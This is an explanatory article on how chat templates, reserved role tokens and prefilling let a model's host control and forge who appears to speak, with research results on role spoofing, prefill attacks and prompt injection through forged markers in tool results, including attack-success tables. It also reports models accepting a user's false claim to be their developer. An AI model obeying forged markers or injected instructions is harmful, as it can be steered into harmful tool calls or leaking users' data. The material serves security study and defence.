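# Host control of chat templates, role tokens and prefilled assistant turns

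## How a conversation becomes one sequence of tokens

A chat template is the program that turns a conversation into a language model's input. A chatbot user sees separate messages, each with a speaker, but the model receives a single sequence of numbers, a few of which mark where each message starts, whose it is and where it ends. The host, meaning whoever runs the model, decides which numbers go in. A host can use the template that came with the model, edit it, or skip it and write the sequence directly, including the markers. It can also write the first words of the model's reply and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling.

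The host's control of these marks matters because companies now train chat models to give some speakers' instructions priority over others'. When an app's standing instructions conflict with a user's request, the model should normally follow the app's. The marks are the only labels in the sequence that identify the speaker, and the host writes them. In a closed service such as ChatGPT, the host is the company that trained the model. Anyone can host an open-weight model, because its trained parameters (its weights) are available to download.

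### Tokens and prediction

A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and gives each one a number, its token id. The open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, share a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). OpenAI's guide to the models' message format (2025) shows a sample reply as token ids. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight ids: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The digit 2 is 17 both times, and 659 is a plus sign together with the space before it.

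A language model does one thing with such a sequence. For every id in the vocabulary, it computes the probability that this id comes next. The host's software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. If *x* is the input and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

*p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · *p*(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

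Each factor depends on the preceding token ids and on the weights. The formula has no separate input for a sender's name, login or permissions, so any information about who is speaking must be encoded in *x* as token ids, like the text itself.

Chat is a convention added to this process, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains how it comes about. Training on a huge body of text first produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given one question from a maths worksheet, a base model may well produce the next question on the worksheet. The developer then trains it further on conversations in a fixed format, so that the most likely continuation of a sequence in that format is a reply.

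The choice of format is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but they use different formats. Mistral-7B-Instruct's format marks the start and end of each user message, and the reply follows directly. Zephyr-7B's format puts a mark naming the speaker before every message. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the other's marks.

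### From a message list to token ids

Applications usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. For example, the company behind a tutoring app for schoolchildren writes one standing instruction, "Give hints, never the final answer", and a pupil types "What is 17 × 24?" The list now contains two messages, the instruction with the role "developer" and the question with the role "user".

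The template works through this list from top to bottom. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains a simplified seven-line example. For each message, the template prints the role between a pair of markers, then the content, then a token that ends the message. After the last message, it prints the marker for the assistant if the host has asked for one. Here is the tutoring conversation after a similar template has run. The markers in capitals are invented for this example.

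`OPEN developer BODY Give hints, never the final answer. CLOSE OPEN user BODY What is 17 × 24? CLOSE OPEN assistant BODY`

| Piece, in order | Function | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN developer BODY | labels the text that follows as the developer's | template, using the role in the list |
| Give hints, never the final answer. | content | the tutoring company |
| CLOSE | ends the message | template |
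| OPEN user BODY | labels the text that follows as the user's | template, using the role in the list |
| What is 17 × 24? | content | the pupil |
| CLOSE | ends the message | template |
| OPEN assistant BODY | opens the assistant's turn | template |

The tokenizer then replaces each piece with its id or ids. Some software does this as a second step, and some produces the ids directly from the list.

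OPEN, BODY and CLOSE stand for reserved tokens. A reserved token is a single token id that the model developer has set aside for structure and that is not meant to occur in ordinary text. The tokenizer never splits it, so it always reaches the model as the same number. The role name between OPEN and BODY can be an ordinary word. In the widely copied format that Hugging Face recommends as a flexible default, any string can be a role. However, a name that never occurred in training would have no trained effect. The tokens that label a message, reserved or not, make up its role marker.

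CLOSE separates messages in the input and serves as a stop signal in the output. When the model produces it, the host's software ends the reply and returns the text. If the software missed the signal, it would keep requesting tokens from the model, which could go on to write the pupil's next message.

The last piece, OPEN assistant BODY, makes the model answer, because the likeliest continuation after it is an assistant's message. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. In the tutoring app, the model could add to the pupil's message, for example with a request to show the working. Llama and Mistral models don't need the opening, because in their formats the reply begins right after the mark that closes the user's message.

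Suppose the model answers with a hint, "What is 17 × 20?", and the pupil writes back "340". The application adds both messages to the list, and the template renders all four from the beginning. This new input is the model's only record of the earlier exchange. Its own hint appears there as text that the host has placed between assistant marks.

### The harmony format

Most of these formats descend from ChatML (Chat Markup Language), which OpenAI introduced for its chat models in 2023 and mentioned briefly in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. OpenAI stopped documenting changes to ChatML that August. By then, according to Asimov's Addendum's *Chat Templates*, it had largely become the default for open-weight models, and many still use variations of it.

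The gpt-oss models use a newer format called harmony, in which every message has a header and a content part. One reserved token (id 200006) starts the message, another (200008) separates the header from the content, and a third (200007) ends the message. The header begins with one of the five roles that OpenAI defines.

| Role | What its messages hold | In the tutoring app |
|---|---|---|
| system | the model's identity, dates, reasoning effort, list of channels, built-in tools | settings from the host's software |
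| developer | the application's instructions and the functions the model may call | the hints-only rule |
| user | typically the input to the model | the pupil's question |
| assistant | the model's output, including its calls to tools | the model's reasoning and its hint |
| tool | the output of a program the model has called | the result from a calculator, if the app offers one |

Harmony uses the word "system" differently from most chat software, which can confuse newcomers. A "system prompt" is usually the text in which an application's makers tell the model how to behave, but Harmony puts that text in the developer message and keeps the system message for configuration. Asimov's Addendum shows that a message the developer sends as "system" reaches the model as "developer", below a true system message that the developer did not write. The tutoring company's two-entry list would therefore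 become three messages. The added system message gives the model's identity as ChatGPT, its knowledge cutoff of June 2024, the current date, a reasoning level of low, medium or high, and the names of the valid channels. The template also puts the heading "Instructions" above the company's one-line rule.

Channels divide up the assistant's own output. The final channel holds text for the end user. The analysis channel holds the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Calls to the application's functions normally go in the commentary channel, along with occasional notes telling the user what the model is going to do. OpenAI warns against showing the analysis channel to end users because it did not train that channel to the same safety standards as final answers. A tutoring app that showed the analysis could also give away the answer, because the model can work out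 408 there even when its final message follows the rule.

The sample reply in OpenAI's guide shows this as token ids. The input ends with the start token and the word "assistant". The model first outputs the token that introduces a channel name (200005), then "analysis" (35644) and the token that opens the content. After a few words of reasoning, it outputs the end token. It then starts a second message by itself, with the start token, "assistant" (173781), the channel token, "final" (17196), the content token and the eight ids of "2 + 2 = 4." The reply ends with a reserved token (200002), at which the host should stop. Another stop token (200012) marks a request for the host to run a tool.

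The role name, token 173781, is the ordinary word "assistant" rather than one of the reserved tokens in the guide. It labels a message only because of its position. The model also produced part of the structure itself, the marker that opens its second message.

Before the next turn, the host replaces the final stop token with the normal end token. It also drops the old reasoning, unless the model is still in the middle of using tools. The model therefore receives an edited history even when everyone follows the instructions.

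### Where the markers get their meaning

Reserved tokens have arbitrary numbers, such as 200006 for the start of a message, and get their effect from post-training. In this stage, which follows training on general text, the developer trains the model on conversations in the chosen format. In these conversations, the text after an assistant marker is a good reply to the text after a user marker, and training adjusts the weights until the model continues new sequences in the same way.

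The ranking of roles also comes from training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI collected examples in which messages with different roles contradicted each other. It then trained the models to follow the system message over the developer message and the developer message over the user message. In the tutoring case, such an example would pair the hints-only rule with a pupil's demand for the answer, and the target reply would be a hint.

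OpenAI's early notes on ChatML, preserved by the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) in *openai's chat markup language*, give some idea of what happens when that training is thin. OpenAI wrote that the markers make the source of each piece of text explicit to the model. But it acknowledged that, although the format had a system marker, it had so far trained on only a few system messages, so its models paid much more attention to user examples. It advised developers whose system message had no effect to try putting the instructions in a user message.

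### The four parties and the instruction hierarchy

Four parties are involved in a conversation like the tutoring one. The *model developer* trains the model and, for an open-weight model, releases the weights. The *host* runs inference, so it holds the weights and decides which token sequence the model receives. The *application developer* builds a product on the model and normally writes the developer message. The *end user* types the requests.

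One organisation or person can play several of these parts. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is the model developer and host, and sometimes the application developer too. A teacher who runs gpt-oss-20b at home and writes a tutoring prompt for it is the host and application developer, and also the end user when trying it out. Hardware is not a major obstacle, since OpenAI says the model needs 16 GB of memory.

Each role is meant to identify who sent a message, but one role can cover more than one source. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, defines a role as the source of a message (OpenAI, 2025). System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the application developer (or possibly OpenAI), assistant messages from the model and tool messages from a program. The user role covers end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want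 to provide to the model". If the tutoring app pastes in a textbook page for reference, that page could therefore have the same role as the pupil's question.

Under the instruction hierarchy, a model is trained to follow the higher-ranked role when instructions conflict. In harmony the order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. If the pupil writes "just tell me the answer", the developer message outranks the request and the model should keep giving hints. If the pupil asks for the hints in French, there is no conflict and the model should comply. Models vary in how reliably they do this, and OpenAI found that both gpt-oss models generally did worse on its hierarchy tests than o4-mini, one of its closed models.

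OpenAI's Model Spec extended this ranking with a "root" level above system messages, for rules that no message can override, and a "guideline" level below user messages, for defaults that context alone can displace. It gave assistant and tool messages no authority of their own, whereas harmony gives them the two lowest ranks. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The division of labour is much as before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new document similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

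### Who runs the template

In a closed service, the company that owns the model runs the template on its own servers. An application developer sends a list of messages and gets a reply, but never handles the token sequence. OpenAI states that it may insert its own system messages, which developers may not know about. Developers often cannot look up the format either. Asimov's Addendum found that most providers publish little or nothing about their templates, and named Anthropic among those that do not disclose them.

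With downloaded weights, the template is text that comes with the tokenizer. Hugging Face encourages people to edit it, and replacing it takes one line of code, but many hosts never change it. OpenAI tells people who use gpt-oss through a provider, or through a program such as Ollama, that they don't need to worry about the format because the software handles it. Only people who build their own inference software have to write the sequence themselves. In both cases the choice belongs to the host, whether a cloud company serving thousands of apps or the teacher with a home computer.

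Whoever controls the template also holds the highest-ranking role. In OpenAI's own service, system messages come from OpenAI, and Interconnects' *gpt-oss* notes that parts of the hierarchy are inaccessible there, while researchers can experiment with it freely in the raw weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI describes the hierarchy as a way for inference providers and application developers to control guardrails "at their respective levels", with the provider on top. The teacher at home is the provider, and so writes the system and developer messages and, if useful, the pupil's and the model's lines too.

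## What the host controls, and why a role marker cannot prove who wrote a message

The teacher at home can write the messages for every role and can also change what happens inside the model. The table orders a host's powers by how deep they reach into the model. This order is for convenience and is not an established classification.

| Level | What the host can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
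| Message content | add, change or delete messages in the list | words that the tutoring company, the pupil or the model never wrote, under normal-looking markers |
| Chat template | change how the list becomes a sequence | a pupil's text under a developer marker, or a conversation with no system message |
| Raw token ids | write the sequence directly | sequences that the template would never produce, such as one with a half-written reply |
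| Choice of output tokens | pick, ban or force tokens during the reply | replies that the model would rarely give by itself |
| Cached internal state | save, swap or edit the numbers the model computes as it reads | internal states that no text would produce |
| Weights | retrain or edit the model | a different model, which may ignore the instruction hierarchy |

A host that only edits the message list is limited to the template's roles and layout. Editing the template removes that limit. A host that writes token ids directly bypasses the template and can put any id in any position within the model's context window, which is 131,072 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

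Because the host's software picks every output token, it can also request the same reply a hundred times and keep the one it likes best, or force the opening words. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the forced case as

*y*ₖ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ)

Here *x* is the input and *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*ₖ are the forced tokens, so the model generates tokens only from position *k* + 1. The probabilities for that token would be the same if the model had generated the first *k* tokens itself. Forcing the start of a reply therefore has the same effect as writing it into the input.

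A model computes a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and the host's software keeps many of them in memory, as cached state, to avoid repeating the work. The host can overwrite these numbers, or add a chosen set of numbers, called an activation vector, while the model is computing. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes how AI companies could make believable promises to their models. It lists activation vectors, prompting and resampling as ways a company might create a version of its model that is confused about the company's honesty rules.

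The host can also change the model permanently by changing its weights. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals, and that it could not then revoke their access. A host that retrains a model to ignore developers doesn't need to forge a developer's message. But retraining takes data, computing power and some skill, while forging a message can take one edited line of text. A host that controls the message content, the template, the token ids and the opening of the assistant's turn can forge a message without retraining the model.

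### Two histories, one sequence

Suppose a cloud company hosts the tutoring app. To shorten conversations and save money, the cloud company secretly replaces the hints-only rule with "Give the final answer straight away". A pupil asks for 17 × 24 and the model replies 408. If the tutoring company had written the new message itself, the template would have produced the same token ids, so the model would have received the same input.

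The general argument has three premises.

1. A model's output depends only on its weights and the sequence it receives.
2. The host can submit any sequence.
3. A genuine history and a forged one can produce the same sequence.

It follows that no trained rule can make the model respond to the difference between the two histories. A history here means the full record of who wrote what. Let *g* be the genuine history, *f* the forged one, *T* the process that turns a history into token ids, and *θ* the weights. If *T*(*g*) = *T*(*f*), then for every reply *y*

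*p*(*y* | *T*(*g*), *θ*) = *p*(*y* | *T*(*f*), *θ*)

Training changes *θ*, but the equation is true for every *θ*, so more examples of forged messages or a better training method would not help in this case. They could still help with clumsier forgeries, which produce a sequence that no genuine history would.

This argument about hosts and role markers is an inference from how chat models work, but two papers from 2026 prove closely related results. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, studied filters that compare an email agent's reply with the emails it has read, to catch instructions that spread between agents. Xiao considered two situations that look identical to the filter, but the reply is permitted in only one. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text must be wrong in one of them. A filter that randomly returns "permitted" with probability *p*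 is right with probability *p* in one situation and 1 − *p* in the other, so it is right half the time if the situations are equally common.

To illustrate the proof, Xiao built 64 pairs of cases, each pair with byte-identical text but opposite permissions. A filter given only the text decided 64 of the 128 cases correctly, and one also given the permissions decided all 128 correctly. The construction guarantees both scores, so they add no evidence beyond the proof. Replacing the filter with the chat model and permission with authorship gives the same result for role markers.

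Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider how well anyone could separate trusted instructions from untrusted text by looking at a model's internal representations. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. With a TV of 0.8, for example, even the best method for telling them apart would be wrong 10% of the time.

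To show that the two kinds of text overlap, Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages. This is weak evidence about whole messages, because the tutoring company and the pupil may both use the word "answer" while the markers still distinguish their messages. For text in context, the paper assumes some overlap instead of proving it. That assumption is unnecessary when the host forges a message, because identical sequences give identical representations. For the tutoring company's message and the cloud company's copy, TV is therefore 0, and even the best method has an error rate of ½.

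### Objections to the premises

With most hosts, the output depends on chance as well as on the weights and the sequence, because the host picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. However, the random numbers contain no information about who wrote the developer message.

A more serious objection is that engineers could give the model a second input that marks where each token came from. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) label every token: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the assistant's earlier words, 2 for the user's text and 3 for outside documents. Their modified model adds a learned set of numbers for the label to each token's representation, and uses the labels to limit how much the assistant's turn can draw on outside documents. The text of a web page can't change the page's label, and attacks almost never succeeded on the four datasets they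 used.

This model's output depends on the labels as well as the tokens, so the premise is false as worded. Zhang and colleagues have the application supply the labels and assume that the attacker controls neither the labelling nor the weights, but a host can control both. The premise must therefore cover everything the host feeds into the model, including labels and cached states. With that change, the argument still holds.

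A model could also use a tool to ask an outside source, such as the tutoring company's server, whether the developer message is real. But the host also writes the tokens of the tool message that would carry the reply. Forethought raises the same problem for a model that tries to check a secret string against a published fingerprint, because the company running the model could fake the tool's result.

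*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a parallel in telephone networks. Control tones once travelled on the same channel as the voice, so people could forge them, and the industry later moved the signals to a separate channel. That stopped callers from sending control signals, but the telephone company could still send any it liked, just as a host can insert any role marker it likes.

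With downloaded weights, the host can clearly submit any sequence. Struppek and colleagues point out that a local host controls the first tokens of the reply and can switch off safeguards outside the model, such as input and output filters. In a closed service, only the company can do these things. Many hosts of open models may never use this control, but the model cannot detect whether its host does.

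The different powers of hosts and users help to explain a disagreement about role markers. Pant and colleagues call them forgeable, because they belong to the same vocabulary as all other text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, argue that the source of each message is easy to confirm. In modern chat software, a user who types the text of a reserved token produces several ordinary tokens instead. The model therefore only needs to find the most recent reserved token that opens a message and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues note that a network with two layers could do this, and gpt-oss-20b has 24. (In practice, they found, models often rely on other cues and get the role wrong.)

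Their method assumes that reserved tokens "can be introduced only through the chat template". This is reasonable when the user is a pupil typing into a well-built app, but a host that writes token ids can break the assumption. A model that applied the method perfectly would then report the forged role every time. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) makes a similar assumption when it contrasts markers, which the provider controls, with writing style, which the attacker controls. Both papers are about outsiders attacking an honest host, so they don't contradict the argument about hosts.

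The remaining premise is that genuine and forged histories can produce the same sequence. One way to challenge it is to add something to genuine messages that a forger can't copy. A secret phrase would stop outsiders from forging messages. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, proposes an "honesty string" that an AI company would use only with true statements and would filter out of everyone else's input. This can work while the company is the host. Any other host must process the message to run the model, so it would see the phrase and could reuse it.

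A digital signature is harder to copy, because it is different for every message and only the holder of a secret key can produce it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a neural network could, in principle, check one. But Finnveden knows of no scheme that a language model could check within its own computation. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) instead has a separate program check the signature, and assumes that this program can be trusted. Even a perfect signature would only partly help, because the host could withhold the signed message, reuse it in another conversation or alter the model that checks it.

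### The marker as evidence

A role marker can't prove who wrote a message, but it can still be good evidence. Its value depends on how often people forge it. The following calculation uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 10% of conversations contain a genuine developer instruction, always with the correct marker. In the other 90% there is no genuine instruction, but a fraction *r* of these conversations contain a forged one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a marked instruction is genuine is

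P(genuine | marker) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × *r*)

| Per 100,000 conversations | Forgeries rare (*r* = 0.01%) | Forgeries common (*r* = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine developer instructions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Forged developer instructions | 9 | 45,000 |
| All marked instructions | 10,009 | 55,000 |
| Share that are genuine | 99.9% | 18.2% |

The first column could describe a closed service where only the company handles token ids. The second could describe a group of hosts who often write developer messages in someone else's name. The marker is right half the time when *r* is about 11%, which falls between the two columns.

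An open-weight model has the same weights on a careful company's server as on a forger's computer, so the same sequence gives the same probabilities in both settings. A model trained to trust every developer marker will be wrong about 0.1% of marked instructions in the first setting and 82% in the second. A model trained to distrust them all will be wrong about 99.9% and 18%, respectively. Training on an equal mixture of the two settings would teach the model that a marker is right about 31% of the time, which is incorrect for both settings.

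The model could do better if it knew which setting it was in. A system message stating that the model is running on a verified service with an honest host would not prove it. The host writes the system message too, and a forger would include the same statement. Any other clue in the input that a forger can copy has the same problem.

Forethought's draft policy addresses a similar problem. It would give companies special tags for statements that a model can trust, and would have them filter those tags out of other people's input. Forethought says that if a large part of a model's use happens where the company can't filter, the company should train the model to understand the limits of enforcement, which means training for a higher *r* in the calculation above. For an open-weight model, the drawback is that honest application developers on honest hosts would also get a more suspicious model.

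Forgeries are also rarer when they are hard to make. Finnveden suggests that a company could back up a promise to a model with many emails, internal messages and records of past promises, in the hope that these would be hard to fake. The host can easily forge a role marker, though, with a handful of token ids.

The model also needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If the developer message says to give hints, the model can reasonably follow it even with an 18% chance that it is genuine, since following a fake one would do little harm. If the message says that the user is a doctor and should receive a patient's records, an 18% chance is far too low to justify sharing them.

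### Authenticity, authority and obedience

Discussions of role markers often combine three separate questions: who wrote the message (*authenticity*), whether that party may give the order (*authority*), and whether the model complies (*obedience*). The tutoring app can have a problem with any one of these without the others.

| Case | Authentic? | Authorised? | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pupil demands the final answer, against the developer's rule, and the model gives it | yes | no | yes |
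| The tutoring company sets the hints-only rule, but the model reveals 408 when the pupil asks for a hint | yes | yes | no |
| The cloud company secretly replaces the rule, and the model gives the final answer | no | no | yes |
| The teacher writes an earlier hint in the model's name to test the app, and the model continues from it as intended | no | yes | yes |

The cloud company lacks authority because of its agreement with the tutoring company, and that agreement is not part of the token sequence. If the agreement allowed the cloud company to edit developer messages, the edit would be legitimate, but the model would receive the same tokens. The teacher's invented hint has a marker for the wrong author, but the teacher is entitled to run the test, and only the model might be deceived.

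Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to treat a message's role marker as a sign of who wrote it, and to obey the message according to that role's rank. A perfect score on a test of conflicting instructions would show that a model follows the markers, but that model would follow a forged developer marker just as well. Edelman and colleagues observe that impersonating a user exploits the hierarchy, whereas many other attacks try to get around it. By the same reasoning, better hierarchy training makes a model more useful both to honest hosts and to hosts that forge messages.

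*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) shows that a model can misjudge who wrote a message without granting extra authority. The experiment used no forged markers. A user claimed to be a developer of each model tested (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2), and all five rejected the claim. The user then asked each model to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer. Claude refused. ChatGPT wrote questions but concluded that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, read detailed answers based partly on public information, and accepted the user as a developer.

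Abbas and Xu then looked at whether this false identity changed what the user could get. Qwen and Mistral answered that it gave the user no new permissions. Llama claimed it could see hidden details of the system it was running on, but refused to give out server names, passwords or keys. The evidence from Qwen and Mistral is limited because the researchers only asked them about permissions and did not test them with restricted requests.

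Abbas and Xu conclude that a user's identity should come from a security system outside the model, such as a login, and that nothing the model writes should be able to change it. For the tutoring company, this would keep a pupil from gaining the "developer" role by persuading the model. It would not protect the company from the cloud host, because the host runs both the login system and the model on the same servers.

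## Forged role markers: the same text as different tokens

A pupil using the tutoring app could type the text of a developer marker into the chat box, followed by a new rule in the tutoring company's name. Someone could also hide the same text in a web page that the app fetches with a search tool. These outsiders control only the characters, which the host's software turns into token ids, so their marker may or may not contain the reserved tokens of a genuine one. A host that forges a marker chooses the ids itself and can always include the reserved tokens.

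### One marker, two encodings

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes two ways of marking a user's message. Mistral's first chat format used short strings in brackets, which the tokenizer handled like any other text, probably as three tokens each, so a user could type the same strings and break the format. Mistral's later tokenizers use markers that exist only as token ids, which the company's code inserts directly. No typed text can produce these ids.

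Many open-weight models fall between these two designs. Their reserved tokens have their own ids but also a written form, and by default the tokenizer matches that form anywhere in the text it receives. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* gives the example of a three-character marker for the start of a text, which normally becomes one token but becomes three, one for each character, with the option `split_special_tokens`. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the twelve characters that open a message can become one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same characters, so a text log of the conversation would not show which one the model received.

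The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticised the default in 2024, comparing it to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command (quoted in Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*). GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) records a practical case in vLLM, a common program for serving models. Text prompts that spelled out an image placeholder could crash the server, because it treated the placeholder as real and looked for an image that wasn't there.

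Edelman and colleagues' method for identifying the true sender assumes that typed markers always become ordinary tokens, which is often untrue of open-weight models. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 popular chat tokenizers and found that every one turned at least one typed marker into a reserved id. For 99.6% of them, this also happened through the standard chat-template function. The protection therefore depends on what the host does with the default settings.

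### Text or token id?

Forged markers can make an inserted instruction much more effective. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It put an instruction into a tool result, either as plain text or inside a forged copy of the model's chat format. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether the model calls a tool the attacker wants, the forged format raised the average attack success rate from 15.13% to 45.90%. On AgentDojo, which has longer tasks such as managing a bank account, the forged format raised it from 5.18% to 32.05%.

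These figures don't show whether the forged format works because of its marker-like text or because of the reserved ids it may also add. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. For each InjecAgent test case, they built three prompts that decode to byte-identical text and a fourth without template markers.

| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
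|---|---|---|
| Reserved | reserved ids | normal tokens |
| Matched | reserved ids | some ordinary words split into extra tokens |
| Split | ordinary tokens | normal tokens |
| Plaintext | none, only role names in plain words | normal tokens |

A direct comparison of Reserved with Split would mix two changes. Splitting the markers removes the reserved ids, but it also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual division of the same text can affect a model's behaviour. Matched controls for the second change. It has exactly as many tokens as Split in every case but keeps the reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues define the *identity gap* as

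Δ = success(Matched) − success(Split)

Both conditions use the same *n* cases, so the gap can also be counted case by case. If the attack succeeds only under Matched in *b* cases and only under Split in *c* cases, then Δ = (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

The main experiment tested two kinds of attack on four model families. In "direct harm" cases the inserted instruction is to make a harmful tool call, and in "data stealing" cases it is to send out a user's data. An attack counts as a success if the model's next output calls the attacker's tool. Each row of the table covers 400 cases. The first four columns of figures are success rates in per cent, and the last is the gap in percentage points.

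| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
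| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On three of the four families, removing the reserved ids lowers the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points, although the text stays the same. The extra tokens make almost no difference, since Reserved and Matched differ by at most 1.7 points. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, an attack with a forged marker made of ordinary tokens succeeds less often than one with no marker.

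The serving software can give slightly different outputs for the same prompt, so Zhan and colleagues ran each experiment three to five times. They counted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run, which excluded only the 0.5-point gap for Qwen3-8B. Matched puts the extra tokens some distance before the first marker, so the team also tried putting them right after a marker to see whether position mattered. The direct-harm gap then fell to 44 points for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed close to 58 for GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

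The gaps are smaller on AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful only if it reaches its goal after the tools have run. Across 409 pairs of user tasks and attacks, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. It was 12.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers tested only on the banking tasks. But the attack succeeds less often in these longer tasks, which leaves less room for a gap. In relative terms, removing the reserved ids cut the attack's success rate against Llama by about 65% on the banking tasks and 60% on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases.

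### Qwen3-8B and the conflicting result

Qwen3-8B is much more sensitive to the text of a marker. Forged markers encoded as ordinary tokens still succeed in 75.3% of direct-harm cases, compared with 20.4% for plain text. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each marker, without changing the number of tokens, success fell by 39 points. The same change shifted success by less than 10 points on every other model.

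Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When the researchers turned this off, success with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly, so the gap widened from 8 points to 50. In a repeat of the experiment, the share of outputs under Split with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model can use its reasoning to infer from the text that a new message has begun, but doesn't need to when it receives the reserved token. Qwen3-32B showed a weaker version of this pattern: the gap was 18 points with reasoning and 35 without.

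In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B, reported in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the role markers into single characters had almost no effect. The probability of the tool call that the attacker wanted went from 100.00% to 99.99%. When they removed the brackets around the markers instead, it fell to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag and does not need particular reserved tokens.

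Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result and argue that the measurement was too close to its ceiling to show an effect. Like Deng and colleagues, they selected cases in which the forged markers worked and plain text did not. The probability that Qwen3-8B would choose the attacker's tool started above 99% in every case, and splitting the markers into characters lowered the average only from 99.998% to 99.860%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same measurement fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When Qwen3-8B wrote complete replies, splitting the markers reduced attack success by 54 points.

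The two measurements also differ in what the model has to do. To measure the probability, Zhan and colleagues wrote the opening of a tool call themselves and looked at which tool the model would name next. This method can't detect when the model would have written a complete reply with no tool call. That could explain part of the difference between 0.14 points and 54.

Deng and colleagues' conclusion is still partly right for Qwen3-8B, where the text of the markers accounts for much of the effect when the tokenizer splits them as usual. It does not extend to the other three families.

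### One learned vector

A model uses a token's id only to look up its input vector, a list of numbers set by training, and computes with that vector. The vectors for reserved tokens may be trained late, because ordinary text doesn't contain those tokens. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models whose new chat tokens were given random vectors, which stayed unchanged until a middle stage of training. In the larger model, the mismatch with the other vectors then made training unstable. The developers fixed this by setting each new vector to the average of the vectors for the pieces of the token's name, then adjusting it briefly before the main training continued.

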